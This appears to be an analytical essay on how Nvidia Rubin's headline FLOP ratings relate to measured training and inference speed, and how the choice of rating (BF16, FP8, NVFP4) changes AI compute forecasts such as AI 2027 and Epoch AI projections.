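Newer systems avoid some of the waiting by running generation and updates in parallel on separate GPUs, so the trainer learns from answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. *ReFlow* (2026) describes this design as increasingly common. The number of GPUs assigned to each job then reflects the split between generation and updates, and the developer can choose different chips for each.

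These shares come from papers about speeding up generation, and their researchers have good reason to study workloads where generation is slow. The leading closed labs don't publish their own splits. Still, the measurements agree in direction, and a forecaster can fairly safely assume that generation takes more than half the GPU time in reinforcement learning.

Generation accounts for a much smaller share of FLOP than of time. Generating a token takes about a third as many FLOP as training on it, so if the trainer goes over each token once, generation uses only about a quarter of the FLOP. In the *RollPacker* measurement, generation took more than three times as long as the updates. If both steps used the same hardware, the GPUs performed FLOP about ten times as fast during updates as during generation.

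This ratio is rough, since it ignores the prompts and any time the GPUs spent waiting. But it shows that multiplying generation time by an inference rating can greatly overstate the compute used. If a Rubin GPU sustains 3.2 petaFLOP/s during updates, as the DeepSeek-V3 pretraining result implies, a tenfold drop during generation would leave about 0.3 petaFLOP/s, less than 1% of the 50 petaFLOP/s inference rating.

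Epoch AI has estimated that final training runs take less than 30% of a lab's research compute. This weakens any forecast that treats a lab's whole fleet as one big pretraining run, but the remaining research compute isn't all inference. Much of it goes to experiments, and many of those are smaller training runs that also include backward passes.

### Memory and the speed of generation

In the prefill stage, a model reads the prompt and stores in the KV cache the keys and values that attention will need later. It then writes the answer one token at a time in the decoding stage. For every token, the chip has to read the weights and the cache from memory again.

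Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models each stage with a simple rule:

time = the larger of (FLOP needed ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Its example is Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on a GB200 rack whose 72 GPUs can together read 576 terabytes per second. With 4-bit weights, the model takes up 500 gigabytes, so one pass through it takes 500 ÷ 576,000 seconds, or about 0.87 milliseconds. One pass can write a token for every user at once, so the users share that time. With an 8,000-token prompt, each user also adds about 0.28 gigabytes of keys and values to read per token.

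For 100 users who each send an 8,000-token prompt and get 1,000 tokens back, the totals are roughly:

| Stage | Time for the arithmetic (ms) | Time to move the data (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 100 | 1 |
| Writing the answers | at most 50 | 920 |

The matrix units are almost idle while the rack generates text. Moving the same job to Rubin, whose memory is 2.4 times as fast, would cut the 920 milliseconds to about 380. The arithmetic would take at most 50 milliseconds even if Rubin's matrix units were no faster than the GB200's. Crediting Rubin with 50 petaFLOP/s instead of 35 therefore makes no difference to the speed of text generation.

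Shorter formats still help, but by reducing the amount of data the chip has to read. A 4-bit weight takes half as many bytes as an 8-bit weight, so the chip can read the model twice as fast. This gain depends on how the weights are stored, so a chip with no 4-bit matrix units would get it too.

The FLOP rating can still matter, because operators have ways to use the idle arithmetic capacity. They can process one user's prompt while generating another's answer, and they can serve more users at once so that each read of the weights produces more tokens. In Epoch AI's model, arithmetic replaces memory bandwidth as the GB200 rack's limit at about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts, or about 130 users with 25,000-token prompts. Above those thresholds, a higher FLOP rate would mean more tokens.

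Speculative decoding also uses spare arithmetic capacity. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. According to Epoch AI, this roughly triples decoding throughput at a fixed number of users. The gain for a whole request is closer to 1.6 to 2 times, because the method doesn't speed up prefill.

In reinforcement learning, no customer is waiting for the answers, so a developer can generate far more of them at once on each GPU than a chat service could, until the chip runs out of memory or arithmetic capacity. Generation may therefore depend more on FLOP/s than it does in a chat service. But chips fall well short of their rated memory speed. When Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 benchmark runs of a similar AI model, it got an efficiency of 65% for arithmetic and only 30% for memory bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure includes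 time spent on communication between GPUs. *SortedRL* also names memory bandwidth as the main constraint on generation.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

If FLOP ratings are a poor guide to inference, forecasters need another measure. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how much of a fixed set of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, each chip can do, and scores it as a multiple of what a GB300 can do.

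Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on the index, although its 8-bit rating is only 2.5 times as high. A GB300 in a rack of 72 linked GPUs has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight. Their ratings differ by only about 10%, so most of that gap must come from the links between GPUs.

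Memory capacity helps explain the 25-fold gap. The figures for Kimi K2.6 above imply about 35 kilobytes of KV cache per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for an agent session of 128,000 tokens. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and the model's weights take up 500. The rest has room for about 31 sessions, or four per GPU. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, enough for the weights and about 4,500 sessions. That is 63 sessions per GPU, or 16 times as many, from the difference in memory capacity alone.

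Storage and software can have similar effects. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, ran 512 coding-agent sessions on a single server of eight B300s. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared flash storage for the KV cache raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold, although the server's FLOP rating stayed the same. Without the storage, 60% of the prefill work went on context that the GPUs had already processed.

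To estimate the world's capacity, Epoch AI combines the index with its data on chip sales. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. For example, if a company with 100 H100s buys 20 GB300s, its 8-bit compute grows 1.5 times, from 100 to 150 H100-equivalents, while its capacity by the inference scores grows six times, from 100 to 600.

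The 4.6 figure depends on the workload Epoch AI chose. In May, Epoch AI used a simpler model and estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4 times a year, the same as its estimate for compute. That model covered only Blackwell chips in 72-GPU racks, so it left out the speedup over H100s, which may explain part of the difference. Growth should also slow once most installed chips are in large linked racks, because a company can make that move only once. Li also expects a slowdown.

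### Rubin's agentic and post-training benchmarks

MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark from MLCommons, measures how well systems serve agents that write code or carry out office workflows. Nvidia (2026) compared its provisional Rubin result with the GB300 on Kimi K3, with each system giving every user at least 50 tokens per second on average:

| | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 | 0.67 |
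| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 | 21 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 | 19 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 | 28 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 | 11 |

A reader could not predict a 28-fold gain per GPU from any row of the data sheet. Nvidia's headline figure is the gain per kilowatt, which is smaller because the Rubin system uses about 2.5 times as much power per GPU.

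Much of the gain depends on the speed required for each user. The GB300 system was handling only one request per GPU, so it was probably close to the fastest it could serve any user, and throughput is very low at that speed. Throughput can fall steeply as speed per user rises. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 requests at about 32 tokens per second each, while the same kind of system produced only 804 when serving five requests at 161 each. Comparing two chips at a speed that only one reaches comfortably will produce a very large ratio.

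Other tests give different ratios. In August, Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) reported up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt in Nvidia's own tests on coding agents. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that a system of 72 Rubin GPUs was only 95% faster than the GB300 on MLPerf, an older style of benchmark.

The reinforcement-learning test in MLPerf Training, which includes both generation and updates, is the most relevant one for training. It uses GRPO on Qwen3.5 397B. On this test, Rubin was only 1.4 times as fast per GPU as the GB300. Nvidia ran it with two inference programs, TensorRT-LLM and vLLM, and finished in 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs.

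The result suggests that reinforcement learning does not yet get the benefit of Rubin's inference gains. If updates ran 1.6 times as fast, as in the smaller pretraining tests, and generation took between 50% and 90% of the time, generation ran only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. That is less than the increase in either FLOP/s or memory bandwidth. Immature software, waiting for slow answers and copying new weights to the generators could all have limited the speedup, but nobody has published a breakdown.

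This benchmark may not resemble the training of agents, whose context grows with each step. In the Endpoints data, the median context rose from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Reinforcement learning on tasks that long would strain memory much as agentic inference does, so it should favour Rubin more than this benchmark does, but no one has measured by how much.

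### Combining generation and updates

Suppose a fleet of GB300s spends 60% of its time generating answers and 40% updating weights, and its owner replaces each GPU with a Rubin. Take 2.4 as the speedup for generation, from the ratio of memory bandwidths, and 1.6 for updates. Dividing each share by its speedup, as for a single training job, gives a weighted harmonic mean:

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.6 ÷ 2.4 + 0.4 ÷ 1.6) = 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2.0

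In GPU-hours, a job that took 600 hours of generation and 400 of updates now takes 250 of each, so 1,000 hours become 500.

The tempting mistake is to average the speedups directly, as 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 2.08. The error is small here because the two speedups are similar, but it grows quickly as they diverge:

| Assumed speedup of generation | Basis | Correct overall speedup | Direct average |
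|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | MLPerf Inference v6.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2.4 | Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 28 | MLPerf Endpoints, per GPU | 3.7 | 17.4 |
| Unlimited | Generation takes no time | 4.0 | unlimited |

The updates alone limit the fleet to a fourfold gain.

The time shares have to be measured on the old chips. On Rubin, generation and updates each take half the time, and with those shares the direct average is correct: 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 2.0. A forecaster who takes a 60% share from a paper should therefore check which hardware it was measured on.

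The formula also assumes that the developer keeps the same number of generated answers per update. If the developer instead keeps spending 60% of the new fleet's time on generation, the fleet generates 2.4 times as many answers but completes only 1.6 times as many updates. Each update then uses 1.5 times as many answers, which may or may not produce a better model.

A forecast of the largest pretraining run should not use these overall speedups, because pretraining has no generation step to speed up, and its backward passes and weight updates still need some higher-precision arithmetic. Using the 3.7 from the table instead of the measured pretraining gains of 1.6 to 1.94 would overstate the run's compute by a factor of 1.9 to 2.3.

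Faster generation can still make a pretraining run bigger by freeing GPUs. If a lab uses 60,000 of its 100,000 GPUs for generation and that work becomes twice as fast, it can move 30,000 GPUs to pretraining without generating any less. The forecaster should add those GPUs to the pretraining chip count and leave the pretraining speed of each GPU unchanged.

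## How the choice of figure changes a compute projection

Nvidia's specifications for Rubin include a ready-made case for a projection. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and rates it in each format, from 2 zettaFLOP/s (2 × 10²¹) in sparse NVFP4 down to 160 exaFLOP/s in BF16. To estimate how much training the site could do in 90 days, a forecaster might take 30% utilization, the low end of the usual range, and multiply:

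training compute = site rating × 0.3 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day

| Row | Site rating (exaFLOP/s) | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | GPUs needed for the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse NVFP4 | 2,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 15,000 |
| Dense NVFP4 | 1,400 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 22,000 |
| FP8 | 700 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 44,000 |
| BF16 | 160 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 193,000 |

The top estimate is 12.5 times the bottom one. The last column gives the number of GPUs needed to train the model behind Nvidia's claim that Rubin needs a quarter of Blackwell's GPUs. That model is a mixture of experts with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Nvidia doesn't state how many parameters each token uses. If each token uses a tenth of them, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, the run takes 6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Less than half of the site could train the model in a month at the sparse rating,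 but training would take almost five such sites at the BF16 rating.

All four site ratings may be somewhat high. A 100-megawatt site with 40,000 GPUs has 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. Rubin's higher power setting uses 2,300 watts for the GPU alone, so an operator would probably run the chips below that setting. But Nvidia's site ratings are 40,000 times the peak performance of one GPU.

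The choice of figure also changes how Nvidia's site compares with an older one. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 Hopper GPUs in March 2025 and drew about 300 megawatts, according to Pilz and colleagues. In BF16, Nvidia's site has 80% of the rated compute of Colossus on a third of the power. In FP8, it has 1.8 times the rated compute of Colossus. Its sparse NVFP4 rating is five times the FP8 rating of Colossus.

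### One utilization figure for four peaks

All four rows describe the same machines, so a run's speed can't be 30% of every rating. Finding the right percentage for each row requires measured speeds.

Meta pretrained Llama 4 Behemoth, a large mixture-of-experts model, in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs and disclosed an average speed of 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU. If the GPUs were H100s, that is 20% of the FP8 peak. Assuming the usual 30% utilization would have given 594 teraFLOP/s from the FP8 peak, which is 52% too high, or 297 teraFLOP/s from the BF16 peak, which is 24% too low.

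Meta's previous flagship, Llama 3 405B, ran at about 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 16,000 GPUs, or 40% of the BF16 peak. Behemoth used FP8, which has twice the peak rating, and ran at almost the same speed. A forecaster who applied the 40% to FP8 would have expected about 790 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The comparison is imperfect because Behemoth is a mixture of experts and used twice as many GPUs, both of which add communication. But such changes tend to accompany a new format.

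Suppose a forecaster takes Behemoth's speed as a guide to Rubin, and assumes that each Rubin GPU will reach the same share of its rating as Meta's GPUs reached of theirs:

| Rating used for both chips | Behemoth's share of the H100 peak | Implied speed of a Rubin GPU (petaFLOP/s) | Compute of the 100 MW site in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 39% | 1.6 | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Dense FP8 | 20% | 3.4 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
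| Sparse (FP8 on the H100, NVFP4 on Rubin) | 10% | 4.9 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

Matching each percentage to its own peak reduces the spread from 12.5-fold to about threefold. Dense NVFP4 has no row because the H100 has no 4-bit units to compare it with.

The remaining gap exists because the ratings grew by different amounts between the H100 and Rubin, and only measurements on Rubin can close it. Rubin's DeepSeek-V3 result implies 3.2 petaFLOP/s per GPU, or 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the site in 90 days. This is close to the FP8 estimate in the table, but partly by luck, because the two runs used different models and probably different formats. At 3.2 petaFLOP/s per GPU, the example model would need about 72,000 Rubins, or nearly two of Nvidia's sites.

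### Growth from Blackwell to Rubin

A wrong rating can still give the right growth rate if it is wrong by the same factor for every chip. From Blackwell to Rubin, the ratings don't have this property. If a company keeps its Blackwell GPUs and adds Rubins, its compute grows by:

fleet growth = 1 + (Rubins added ÷ Blackwells owned) × (Rubin's speed ÷ Blackwell's speed)

The table shows a company that adds one Rubin for every Blackwell it owns.

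| Figure used | Growth of a GB300 fleet | Growth of a GB200 fleet |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.6x | 2.6x |
| Dense NVFP4 | 3.3x | 4.5x |
| Sparse NVFP4 | 3.5x | 3.5x |
| FP8 | 4.5x | 4.5x |
| Rubin's sparse rating over Blackwell's dense one | 4.3x | 6.0x |
| Measured training speed | 2.4x to 2.9x | 2.8x to 3.5x |

For a GB300 fleet, the measured row uses the gains of 1.4 to 1.94 times in Nvidia's November results. For a GB200 fleet, it multiplies those gains by about 1.3, the GB300's gain over the GB200. BF16 gives the most accurate growth for the GB300 fleet and is slightly low for the GB200 fleet. This weakens the argument that FP8 is the better figure because developers now train in it. FP8 gives a reasonable estimate of Rubin's level, but among the consistent units it gives the highest growth for a GB300 fleet, because Nvidia widened the FP8 hardware in Rubin but not in the GB300.

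The error is smaller when a company buys fewer Rubins. Adding one Rubin for every four GB300s grows the fleet 1.9x in FP8, 1.4x in BF16 and 1.35x to 1.5x by measured speed. A forecast for the first year of Rubin shipments can therefore still be useful with a poorly chosen rating, but a forecast for a lab that moves entirely to Rubin can't.

Extending the table to Rubin Ultra takes some guesswork, because Nvidia hasn't published dense ratings for it. The reported 100 petaFLOP/s is probably a sparse figure for a four-die package, which Nvidia may have dropped. If the four-die version ships and is twice as fast as Rubin in every format, a company that adds one Rubin Ultra for each Rubin it owns would multiply its total compute (GB300s included) by 2.2 in BF16, 2.4 in dense NVFP4 and 2.6 in FP8. If Rubin Ultra has two dies and matches Rubin's speed, the multipliers are 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8. Either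 way, the three ratings again give similar growth, and they disagree widely only in the year Rubin arrives.

### A jump that looks like a trend

A temporary gap between FLOP figures causes a lasting error in a projection if a forecaster fits a growth rate across it. The simplest way to make this mistake is to record older chips in one format and newer ones in another. In BF16, the H100 of 2022 is rated at 0.99 petaFLOP/s and Rubin, four years later, at 4. That is growth of 1.42x a year, which would lead to a 16 petaFLOP/s chip in 2030. If the forecaster instead enters Rubin at its dense NVFP4 rating of 35 petaFLOP/s, growth appears to be 2.44x a year, and the projection for 2030 rises to 1,240 petaFLOP/s.

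The entry for Rubin was 8.75 times too high for a BF16 series, but the 2030 forecast is 77 times too high, which is 8.75 squared. One factor of 8.75 comes from the change of unit, and the other comes from assuming that an equally large change will happen again by 2030. Nvidia has no shorter format planned that could produce such a change.

If the unit changes by a factor J within a period of T years, a line from the first point to the last multiplies the apparent yearly growth by J^(1/T). Forecasts often use a least-squares fit instead, which can distort growth more. A jump in the middle of an evenly spaced series multiplies the fitted growth by J^(1.5/T), because the points before the jump pull the line down and those after it pull the line up. If true growth is 2.5x a year over six years, and the series switches from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings halfway through, which doubles the figures, the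 fit gives about 3.0x a year. Five years later, the forecast is 2.4 times too high, on top of the doubling.

The remedy is to convert the whole series to one unit before fitting, or to estimate the jump separately:

log(compute) = a + b × year + j × (0 before the change, 1 after it)

Here b measures the growth and j measures the jump. A forecaster projects future growth using b and keeps j fixed. The second method needs several data points on each side of the change, which aren't yet available for Rubin.

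A compute series can jump even when it uses one consistent unit, and Epoch AI's is about to as sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips enter it. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Nvidia, whose chips supply over 60% of total compute according to Epoch AI's sales data, had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

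Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia supplies 60% of new capacity too, that all of it is GB300s, and that customers then buy the same number of Rubins. Other companies' sales stay the same. New capacity still grows:

| Unit | Growth in new capacity with no increase in chips sold |
|---|---|
| 8-bit ratings | 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 = 2.5x |
| BF16 ratings | 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 = 1.4x |
| Measured training speed | 0.6 × (1.4 to 1.94) + 0.4 = 1.2x to 1.6x |

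The 8-bit figure would show a full year of normal growth even if chip sales did not rise. If customers also bought 1.6 times as many chips, it would show 4x growth, and a forecaster might conclude that growth was speeding up. The following year, growth would return to 1.6x if the next chip had the same 8-bit rating.

The jump is partly real, since a developer who trains in FP8 gets more from Rubin than one who trains in BF16. But the developer gets this benefit only once, when switching chips, and judging by measured speeds, it is well below 3.5x.

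### The AI 2027 forecast

Many later forecasts have borrowed from or argued with the compute supplement to AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. The supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That is about 2.25x a year, the product of 1.35x from more efficient chips and 1.65x from making more of them.

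The forecast then estimates the compute for a single training run by multiplying the world's compute stock by the leading company's share, the fraction of that share the company uses for training, and the length of the run. The largest run, for a fictional model called Agent-2, starts in April 2026 and takes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Dean measured the chip stock in H100-equivalents by total processing performance and the training runs in 16-bit FLOP, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100-equivalent and 30–40% utilization. The two units agree for Hopper and the GB200, so the conversion was harmless when Dean was writing.

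Dean expected Rubin to reach 6 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.4 times the B200. The supplement attributes the gain to larger dies (1.2x), a better manufacturing process (1.7x) and other improvements (1.1x), which multiply to 2.2x. Nvidia's figure turned out to be 4 petaFLOP/s, so the forecast was 50% too high in 16-bit FLOP/s. But Dean measured the world's compute stock in total processing performance. In that unit, 6 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits comes to 96,000, which is 31% below Rubin's real value of 140,000.

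Dean noted that the supplement didn't account for Nvidia's March 2025 announcement about Rubin. In replies to readers, Dean counted 16-bit FLOP. Dean estimated that the gain from Blackwell to Rubin was about 2.0x after adjusting for die size, and that an early version of Agent-2 would use 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2026. Rubin's real gain, on dies of roughly the same size, is 1.6x in BF16 and 3.5x in FP8, so 2.0x is closer to the BF16 figure. In 8-bit FLOP, the Agent-2 estimate would be 2 × 10²⁸ if the machines were Blackwells and 4.4 × 10²⁸ if they were Rubins, by the chips' ratings.

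Replacing the rating has a large effect on the last year of the forecast. Dean assumed that the industry would make AI chips with the area of 25 million H100s in 2027, and that each H100-sized piece would be 2.4 times as powerful as an H100. A Rubin GPU has two dies of about that size. If all of the area went to Rubin, the forecast would change as follows:

| Figure for Rubin | H100-equivalents per die | Made in 2027 (millions) | Stock at end of 2027 (millions) | Growth in 2027 |
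|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.0 | 50 | 90 | 2.3x |
| Dean's assumption | 2.4 | 60 | 100 | 2.5x |
| Measured training speed | 3.0 to 3.8 | 75 to 94 | 115 to 134 | 2.9x to 3.3x |
| FP8 or total processing performance | 4.4 | 110 | 150 | 3.8x |
| Dense NVFP4 over the H100's FP8 | 8.8 | 221 | 261 | 6.5x |
| Sparse NVFP4 over the H100's FP8 | 12.6 | 316 | 356 | 8.9x |

The stock at the end of 2026 stays at Dean's 40 million in every row, which is the mistake of changing units midway. The last two rows show how quickly the resulting error grows. Real production also includes Google's, Amazon's and older Nvidia chips, so even the FP8 row is an upper bound.

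The projected training runs are more accurate than the assumption about Rubin behind them. A Rubin GPU is 8.8 H100-equivalents by total processing performance, so Dean's conversion would give it 8.8 petaFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, more than twice what it can do. But 30–40% of that figure is 2.7 to 3.5 petaFLOP/s, and the DeepSeek-V3 result implies 3.2. Someone who applied Dean's method to Rubin today would get roughly the right amount of training compute but would wrongly label it all as 16-bit. Because 3.2 petaFLOP/s is 80% of Rubin's BF16 peak, the runs would have to use a lot of 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic to reach those totals.

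### Projections to 2030

Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to the 57 AI supercomputers that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started operating between 2019 and early 2025. Performance in 16-bit FLOP/s grew 2.5x a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6x. Extending this trend, they project 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2030, for a machine that would draw 9 gigawatts.

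Keeping to 16 bits protected this fit from a jump, but it leaves readers to work out what to compare it with. At the density of Nvidia's 100-megawatt site, 9 gigawatts would hold 3.6 million Rubins. Such a machine would have:

- 72% of the projected 2030 performance in BF16
- 3.2 times the projection in FP8, or 1.6 times if the projection is first converted to 8-bit FLOP/s
- 6.3 times the projection in dense NVFP4
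- 9 times the projection in sparse NVFP4

In BF16, the projection needs chips that do about 1.4 times as much work per watt as Rubin. Pilz and colleagues found that energy efficiency improved 1.34x a year, so that would take a little more than a year, and more than three years remain. The forecast depends more on whether anyone will build a 9-gigawatt site.

For forecasting training speed, the 2030 machine is equivalent to 20 million H100s. At Rubin's measured speed, the 3.6 million Rubins would match 22 to 27 million H100s, so a company with enough power and money could already match the projection with today's chips. Using the BF16 rating would make the Rubins appear to fall short. Using the FP8 rating would overstate their margin over the projection, because it equates them to 32 million H100s.

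In Epoch AI's newer data on the largest data centres, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, which is faster than the 2.5x above. This series counts H100-equivalents using 8-bit ratings, but for Nvidia's chips that doesn't explain the faster growth, because their 8-bit and 16-bit ratings grew at the same rate through the GB200 and GB300. The newer series also covers a shorter period and tracks only the record holder. The choice of rating will affect the count from the first large Rubin site on, because the same site would count as 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents in FP8 as in BF16.

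### A 2026 forecast based on power

Some forecasts start from electricity instead of chips, which seems to avoid the choice of rating. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from OpenAI's disclosed data-centre capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Using assumptions about which Nvidia chips the company used, it converts these to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and expects their compute to grow about fourfold over the year, compared with about threefold for the world as a whole.

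The rating returns in the conversion from gigawatts to chips:

| Fleet | Million H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 0.9 |
| Rubin site, BF16 | 1.6 |
| Rubin site, measured training speed | 2.4 to 3.0 |
| Rubin site, FP8 | 3.5 |

OpenAI's figure grew about 1.3x a year. Extending that trend by two years gives 1.6 million per gigawatt at the end of 2027, which matches the BF16 figure for a site that uses only Rubin GPUs. With FP8 ratings, the Rubin figure would be more than twice the trend's. Nvidia's density of 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt is its own figure for a well-designed site, so a real fleet would probably have fewer.

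The same article says OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 and uses 12 as an example. Suppose OpenAI has 5.5 gigawatts and 6.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, then adds 6.5 gigawatts of Rubin alone, which is 2.6 million GPUs. Its power grows 2.2x in 2027, while its compute grows 2.5x if counted in BF16 and 4.4x if counted in FP8. If the older fleet behaves like GB300s, OpenAI's training capacity grows 2.3x to 2.9x.

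The fourfold growth of recent years would seem to continue through 2027 if compute is counted in FP8, but it would slow sharply if compute is counted by measured training speed. The two measures therefore lead to opposite answers to the article's question of how long the leading labs can keep growing at their recent pace.

Forecasts of each lab's share of compute depend less on the choice of figure than forecasts of total compute. In the article's calculation, if the two leading labs' compute grows 33% faster each year than the world's, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. A wrong chip rating cancels out of this calculation if everyone buys the same mix of chips, but not if the mix differs. Anthropic rents many of its chips from Google and Amazon, so counting Rubins in FP8 or NVFP4 would raise the projected shares of labs that rely more heavily on Nvidia.

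None of these published forecasts uses Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s. The closest equivalent is a reader's own calculation that multiplies a chip count from one source by the figure in the top row of the data sheet.

### Does the headline overstate growth in training compute?

The case that it does rests on five premises, which differ a good deal in strength.

1. Rubin's headline rating counts work that training doesn't use. A defender could answer that Rubin's compression needs no retraining, so a sparse training method may follow. Nvidia hasn't announced one. The premise holds, and a published sparse training run of good quality would overturn it.

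2. A training run can't use the dense 4-bit rating throughout, because current recipes keep part of the work in longer formats. Nemotron 3 Ultra is the best evidence on the other side. It shows that 4-bit operations belong in a count of training compute. It doesn't show that a run can do 35 petaFLOP/s of them, or that labs outside Nvidia train this way. The premise holds, although the share of work in 4 bits could rise quickly.

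3. Rubin's training speed has grown less than its headline rating. Measured against the GB300, the sparse rating rose 2.5x and training speed 1.4x to 1.94x. The objection here is a serious one, because these are Rubin's first results, and better software could lift the best of them to 2.5x. The GB300 would have to stay at its current speed for that to happen, however, and the other tests have further to go. The premise holds for now, and it is the one most likely to weaken during 2027.

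4. Generating text during training doesn't rescue the headline. Dean expected pretraining to take only a twentieth of the leading company's training compute by late 2027, and training runs to take only a fifth of its total, which would make pretraining about 1% of everything. On that view, a low pretraining speedup barely matters. It is a good objection to using pretraining speed for a lab's whole fleet, but it doesn't support the 50, because memory usually limits text generation. Rubin's gain on the reinforcement-learning benchmark was 1.4x, while its gain on Nvidia's agent benchmark was more than tenfold per watt. Neither is close to 2.5x. The premise holds for the rating, but growth in the compute that labs use to build models could turn out to be higher than the headline suggests.

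5. Forecasters apply the headline without lowering utilization. If they lowered it enough, the higher rating would do no harm. As a description of the specialists, this premise fails. Dean, Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI all chose 16-bit ratings, 8-bit ratings or total processing performance, and Nesov halved the sparse figure in 2025 to get a dense one. It describes launch coverage much better, and anyone who applies 30% to the first row of a data sheet.

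If the first four premises hold, the headline figure overstates growth in training speed from the GB300 to Rubin by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The factor is about 2.0 to 2.7 for Nvidia's launch comparison, which put Rubin's sparse 50 petaFLOP/s beside the GB200's dense 10. FP8 ratings also overstate growth, since they rose 3.5x from the GB300 to Rubin. A forecaster who switches from the sparse figure to FP8 therefore gets a more accurate level of compute but a less accurate growth rate, too high by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5.
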